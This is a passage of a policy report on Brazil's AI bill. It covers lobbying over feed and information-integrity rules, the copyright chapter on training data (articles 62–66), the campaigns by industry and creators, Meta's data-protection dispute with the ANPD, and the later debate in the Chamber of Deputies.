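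Núcleo's sources also described Marcos Rogério as a spokesperson for big tech on the committee, but he had political reasons of his own. He led the opposition in the Senate and belonged to the same party as Gomes and Izalci Lucas. In his speech he linked the AI bill to the Supreme Court's debate that week on Brazil's main internet law, and insisted that only elected representatives could regulate online speech. Given those views, he could have proposed the same amendments without any company asking him to.

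The opposition's role in the information integrity cuts is better documented. Marcos Rogério said he had worked hard to get the concept out of the text, and Brasil de Fato attributes the two deletions to an opposition request. Fernandes blamed pressure from Gomes's political base, which supported former president Jair Bolsonaro. Companies may have strengthened that pressure. Núcleo wrote for the Rainforest Journalism Fund that their lobbying amplified opposition senators' fears of censorship, but it did not name a company.

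Less evidence connects the CNI with either change, and its members had more to gain from the lighter rules on assessments. On 5 December, Gomes thanked the CNI for signalling that it agreed with his text. But Brasil de Fato blamed the CNI, along with technology companies and right-wing parties, for the failure of an earlier attempt to hold the committee vote. If so, the CNI was partly responsible for the delay, during which the bill remained open to amendment.

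Data Privacy Brasil supported passing the bill without these concessions. On 3 December, the day Gomes filed the version without the feed entry, the group's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) endorsed the 28 November text, which still included that entry. The group regretted the loss of protections for workers but considered that text a balance between innovation and rights. It called the manoeuvring of powerful sectors of industry "extremely worrying".

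### The debate in the Chamber

The argument over the risk rules continued after the bill reached the Chamber of Deputies. In August 2025 the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) called for the preliminary assessment in article 12 to become compulsory again. The coalition, which includes Fernandes's institute, argued that this would not hold back innovation, because article 1 already exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. It added that small and medium-sized companies could have simpler requirements.

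This would require companies to examine a system's risks before release instead of leaving that first step optional. It would not put feeds back on the high-risk list or remove article 77. Until the deputies vote, the Senate's wording on feeds and information integrity remains the text under review.

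## The copyright chapter on AI training data

On 3 December 2024, two days before the CTIA's vote, 22 business associations asked senators to take the copyright chapter out of the AI bill. Senators kept it as articles 62 to 66 of the text they passed on 10 December. The chapter would require AI developers to disclose the protected works they use, respect owners' refusals and pay for the use of those works.

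### What articles 62 to 66 require

*Indicação 76/2026* (Gandelman, 2026) reproduces the articles as the Senate approved them. Article 62 requires developers to publish on an easily accessible website a summary of the protected content they used. They may leave out trade secrets, and a later regulation would settle the details. The chapter defines development to include testing, validation and application as well as training.

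Article 63 makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Scientific, research and educational institutions, museums, public archives and libraries may mine protected works for AI research and development. They need lawful access and a non-commercial purpose, and may use only as much as the task requires. They must not harm the owners' economic interests, compete with the works' normal exploitation, or display or distribute the works. The exception does not cover institutions linked to a for-profit supplier of AI systems, so a company could not train its models through a university laboratory it controls.

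On the day of the Senate vote, Congresso em Foco and Brasil de Fato reported that the exception covered journalism. Earlier versions of the bill mentioned it, but the text that went to the Chamber does not, so a newsroom that mines social media for false claims cannot rely on article 63. Schirru quotes the article in *Audiência Pública* and adds "(and journalism?)".

Article 64 lets owners forbid any use that the exception in article 63 does not cover. If they object only after training, the company may still owe damages. Article 65 requires payment for the use of protected content in mining, training or development. Congresso em Foco described this as a duty for systems offered commercially, but the final wording does not limit it to those systems. Institutions covered by article 63 presumably do not have to pay, though article 65 does not explicitly exempt them.

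Copyright owners may negotiate individually or through collective societies, and may license their works for free. The payment depends partly on the size of the company and on how far the system's output competes with the originals. Owners who live abroad qualify for payment only if their country gives Brazilians equivalent protection. Article 66 requires AI systems to respect people's rights over their image and voice.

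The bill gives copyright owners a right to refuse and a right to payment, but it does not require developers to ask first. In this respect, the chapter gives owners less than they already have. Brazil's 1998 copyright law requires their prior and express authorisation, as the Culture Ministry pointed out in slides for a September 2025 hearing, published by the Câmara dos Deputados. The ministry counted at least six violations of that law for every work a developer uses without permission.

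### A model trained on songs and news

Suppose a company in São Paulo trains a chatbot on Brazilian songs and a newspaper's archive. It cannot use the research exception, because its purpose is commercial. It must publish a summary of the protected material, leave out any works whose owners have refused, and pay the other owners. A music rights society could negotiate for many songwriters at once, and the newspaper could make its own deal.

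The money would go to the copyright owners, who are not always the authors. A songwriter who has signed the rights over to a publisher might receive nothing directly. Copyright protects the wording of a newspaper article but not the facts in it, so a chatbot can take readers from the newspaper by retelling a reporter's findings in new words.

Sérgio Branco, a director of ITS Rio, discussed what would happen if the company trained the same model in the United States at a hearing in August 2026, according to the Senado Federal transcript. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, the law of the country where an owner claims protection governs the claim. Branco argued that a Brazilian author would have to contest the training where it took place, and might get nothing if that country allowed it for free. On this reading, Meta would pay much less under the chapter if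 it trained its models abroad instead of in Brazil.

### The industry's letter

The associations argued in Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024) that having to pay for training data and disclose it would make it unviable to train any commercial model in Brazil. They expected developers to train fewer models on Brazilian Portuguese, which would leave tools that represent the country less well and worse software for farmers, researchers and public services. They also predicted lost jobs and less investment in data centres.

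They wrote that Japan and Singapore broadly permit training, while the European Union allows the analysis of publicly available works unless owners object by technical means. They called the Brazilian proposal the world's strictest copyright regime for AI training. Their first request was to remove the chapter and debate copyright separately. Failing that, they wanted the law to declare training legal and give owners a right to opt out.

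| Sector | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Technology and digital business | ABDC (data centres), ABES (software), ABRIA (AI), ABStartups, Assespro, Brasscom, Câmara-e.net, Fenainfo, Instituto Brasileiro Digital, Movimento Inovação Digital |
| Agriculture and its suppliers | ABAG, Abisolo, Abrabor, Abrasem, AMA Brasil, Anapa, Andav, CropLife Brasil, Sociedade Rural Brasileira |
| General business | Adial, Amcham Brasil, Movimento Brasil Competitivo |

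Meta did not sign the letter, but Câmara-e.net, which represents Meta, did. The Digital Council and the CNI did not sign. The letter does not name its drafters or the associations' member companies. It is good evidence of what organised business wanted, but Meta's tie to one of 22 associations does not make the letter a statement of Meta's position.

The associations' strongest argument was that requiring payment could push training abroad, since a developer that can train elsewhere without paying has a reason to do so. Branco, who does not oppose payment in principle, also fears that training will move abroad and Brazil will import the finished models. Those models could still learn from Brazilian works on the open internet, so they would not necessarily lack Brazilian data. The associations gave no estimate of what licences would cost. They also referred to disclosure of datasets, but the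 text the Senate passed provides for a summary that protects trade secrets.

The companies' first request, to remove the chapter, would not have made training legal. The 1998 copyright law would still have applied, including its requirement of prior authorisation. Companies would have avoided a new, explicit duty to pay but remained exposed to lawsuits. The opt-out they requested as a fallback would have been worth more to them.

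### The creators' campaign

Creators had begun lobbying eight months earlier, with an open letter dated 8 April 2024 (available from Pro-Música Brasil). Arts and journalism groups sent it with two lawyers' bodies, the IAB and the copyright commission of the Brazilian bar association. They argued that developers were already using protected works on a massive scale without permission, which devalued the originals and hurt their creators. They also warned that technology giants could absorb Brazil's cultural heritage and give nothing back.

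They asked for prior consent, control over how developers used their works, and payment. They opposed any exception for commercial training and wanted non-commercial exceptions to be narrow. They also wanted developers to be liable for damage without proof of fault and to bear the burden of proof in disputes. Gomes received the proposals, according to Pro-Música Brasil's *Mercado fonográfico defende a criatividade humana* (2024).

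The final chapter met many of the creators' demands. It includes payment, some transparency and an exception limited to non-commercial uses. But it does not require their prior consent, and the duty to publish a summary gives them far less control than they had asked for.

Well-known artists kept the issue in public view. On 10 December the singers Paula Lima, Paula Fernandes, Marina Sena and Otto, the actor Paulo Betti and the producer Paula Lavigne were among those who met Pacheco before the Senate voted. Lavigne, president of the artists' association Procure Saber, told Congresso em Foco that the right they were defending didn't belong only to musicians and actors. Quoting Gomes, she said it also covered newspaper articles, literature and even cake recipes.

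News publishers had their own commercial reasons to join. A legal right to payment and a right to refuse the use of their work would strengthen them in licensing talks with AI companies. They were also losing readers to automated summaries. At the August 2026 hearing, Marcos Alves de Souza, the Culture Ministry's secretary for copyright, cited a European Parliament study in which the share of Google searches that ended without a click on any site rose from 56% in 2024 to almost 69% in May 2025.

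### Why the chapter survived

Gomes accepted at least part of Senator Mecias de Jesus's proposal to take recommendation systems off the high-risk list, but not his amendment on copyright. That amendment, number 161, would have allowed training on protected works and deleted the duty to pay. It set conditions for mining on the security of copies and the protection of personal data, but did not bar commercial use. The text the Senate passed has a similar rule on storing copies securely, but it keeps the duty to pay and limits the mining exception to non-commercial use.

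Data Privacy Brasil warned on 3 December that traditional industry and big technology companies were trying to remove both the copyright chapter and the rule on feeds. It did not name Meta. The most likely explanation for the different results is who opposed each change and what the opposition parties cared about.

Artists, record companies and publishers would lose money if the chapter were removed, and they had organised early. They could send famous people to the Senate, and news companies supported them. Digital rights groups defended the rule on feeds, but no industry stood to make money from it.

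The censorship argument also had little force against the copyright chapter, because a duty to pay for songs and articles does not let a regulator decide what is true. Marcos Rogério's objections concerned free expression, and Brasil de Fato quotes him as content with Gomes's compromise once the provisions he objected to had changed. Deleting the chapter would also have meant opposing property rights that the constitution guarantees to authors, an awkward position for conservative senators. This account is an inference from the politics of the vote, since neither side publicly described the chapter as part of the deal.

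Gomes gave creators only part of what they wanted. Another amendment by de Jesus, number 220, would have let owners use automated means to refuse the use of individual works. De Jesus argued that this would make refusal practical at scale without harming AI companies, but Gomes recommended rejecting the amendment on the Senate floor.

### Meta's use of Brazilian users' posts

While senators were revising the bill, Meta was in a separate dispute over AI training in Brazil. It had changed its privacy policy to let it train generative AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. On 26 June 2024 the consumer group Idec (2024) complained to the consumer secretariat, the competition authority and the data protection authority, the ANPD.

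Idec said Meta had notified users in Europe, where it then suspended the plan under pressure from regulators, but had not notified users in Brazil. Meta relied on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that lets a company process some personal data without consent. Idec objected that this ground could not cover sensitive data, such as biometric information in photographs. It also argued that people who joined a social network would not expect the company to train AI on their posts, and that "training AI" was a means rather than a specific purpose. Users had a right to object, but Idec said Meta made that right hard to exercise.

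On 2 July the ANPD suspended the new policy and set a daily fine of R$50,000 for non-compliance, Congresso em Foco reported. The ANPD cited an imminent risk of serious harm to users' fundamental rights. Meta said it was disappointed and called the order "a setback for innovation" and competitiveness in AI. The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier to object and leave out the data of under-18s for the time being.

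The case was mainly about data protection law. Idec also invoked consumer law, but not copyright. A photograph on Instagram can be both personal data and a work protected by copyright. Data protection law requires Meta to have a valid ground for using information about a person, but it does not entitle that person to a licence fee. The copyright chapter would give the photographer a claim to payment even if nobody appeared in the picture.

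On the day of the suspension, the ANPD's director, Miriam Wimmer, said the authority could enforce a future AI law, and the text the Senate passed makes it the coordinator of the new regulatory system. Meta's recent dispute with the ANPD therefore gave it another reason to care about the bill, since the authority would oversee its AI, but the dispute is not evidence that Meta lobbied on the copyright chapter.

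### The argument in the Chamber

The Chamber's special committee heard both sides in September 2025. In slides published by the Câmara dos Deputados, rights holders asked deputies to keep the articles, beginning with the duty of disclosure. A week later, the free-market think tank Instituto Millenium proposed rewriting four of them (Câmara dos Deputados, *IA Generativa e Direitos Autorais*, 2025). The federal government wanted to strengthen the chapter, and Souza described its proposals at the August 2026 hearing.

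| Provision | Instituto Millenium | Federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (art. 62) | Name only the database | No change described |
| Mining exception (art. 63) | Extend to any organisation, including companies, that does not reproduce the works | No change described |
| Refusal (art. 64) | Allow mining unless the author has objected beforehand in machine-readable form | Make online services provide technical means of refusal, and ban retaliation against owners who use them |
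| Payment (art. 65) | Encourage voluntary agreements instead | Require payment for any system on the Brazilian market, wherever the company trained it |

The two sides disagree about whether training a model copies the texts it uses. Instituto Millenium says a machine that mines a text learns from it without copying it, so the law should regulate a model's output rather than its training data. Souza replied in August that mining reproduces a work, and that converting it into tokens, the small units a language model processes, reproduces it again. A court might have ruled on the question in a lawsuit by the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo against OpenAI, but the parties settled. Companies also settle to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial, so Souza's description of the settlement as a kind of confession is too strong.

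The government's proposal on payment matters most for Meta. It would close the gap that Branco identified, so a company could no longer avoid payment by training abroad. The rule on refusal would probably also apply to Meta because it operates Facebook and Instagram. The government also wants to give individual creators a right to payment that they cannot sign away, and to have collective societies negotiate for them and for small businesses.

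On 8 July 2026 Gandelman, who chairs the IAB's copyright committee, warned that deputies were discussing whether to delete all or part of the chapter. She did not say who had proposed the deletion. In August, Congress's Social Communication Council, an advisory body separate from the Chamber's committee, held the hearing where Souza and Branco spoke. The council's president, Patrícia Blanco, said it was still waiting for the rapporteur's report, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

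Much of the hearing concerned who in journalism would get the money. Folha and its rival O Estado de S. Paulo had both reached agreements with OpenAI, but Souza warned that only large publishers might be able to get such deals. Confidentiality clauses also make it impossible to tell whether the deals are fair to journalists. Branco worried about small AI developers. Large technology firms can afford licences but start-ups may not be able to, so a uniform duty to pay could protect the companies it was meant to restrain. He suggested lighter terms for smaller developers.

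Luca Schirru, a copyright specialist at the federal research institute Ibict, agreed that large commercial developers should pay, but wanted journalism back in the mining exception. He had earlier drafted recommendations to the Chamber for EGEDA Brasil, a society that collects royalties for audiovisual works. At the hearing he proposed a levy on large generative AI companies to finance culture, public AI infrastructure and a basic income for creative workers. Money from the levy could reach freelancers and independent outlets that have no licensing deals. Marina Pita, of the president's communications office, replied that a levy could not replace copyright, because copyright is a private right and owners could still sue. She preferred collective licensing, with the market setting the price.

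*Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the bill before the Chamber still required payment to rights holders. No one from Meta was on the list of speakers at the August hearing. Meta's nearest thing to a public position is its protest against the ANPD's July 2024 order, which concerned personal data, not payment for protected works.
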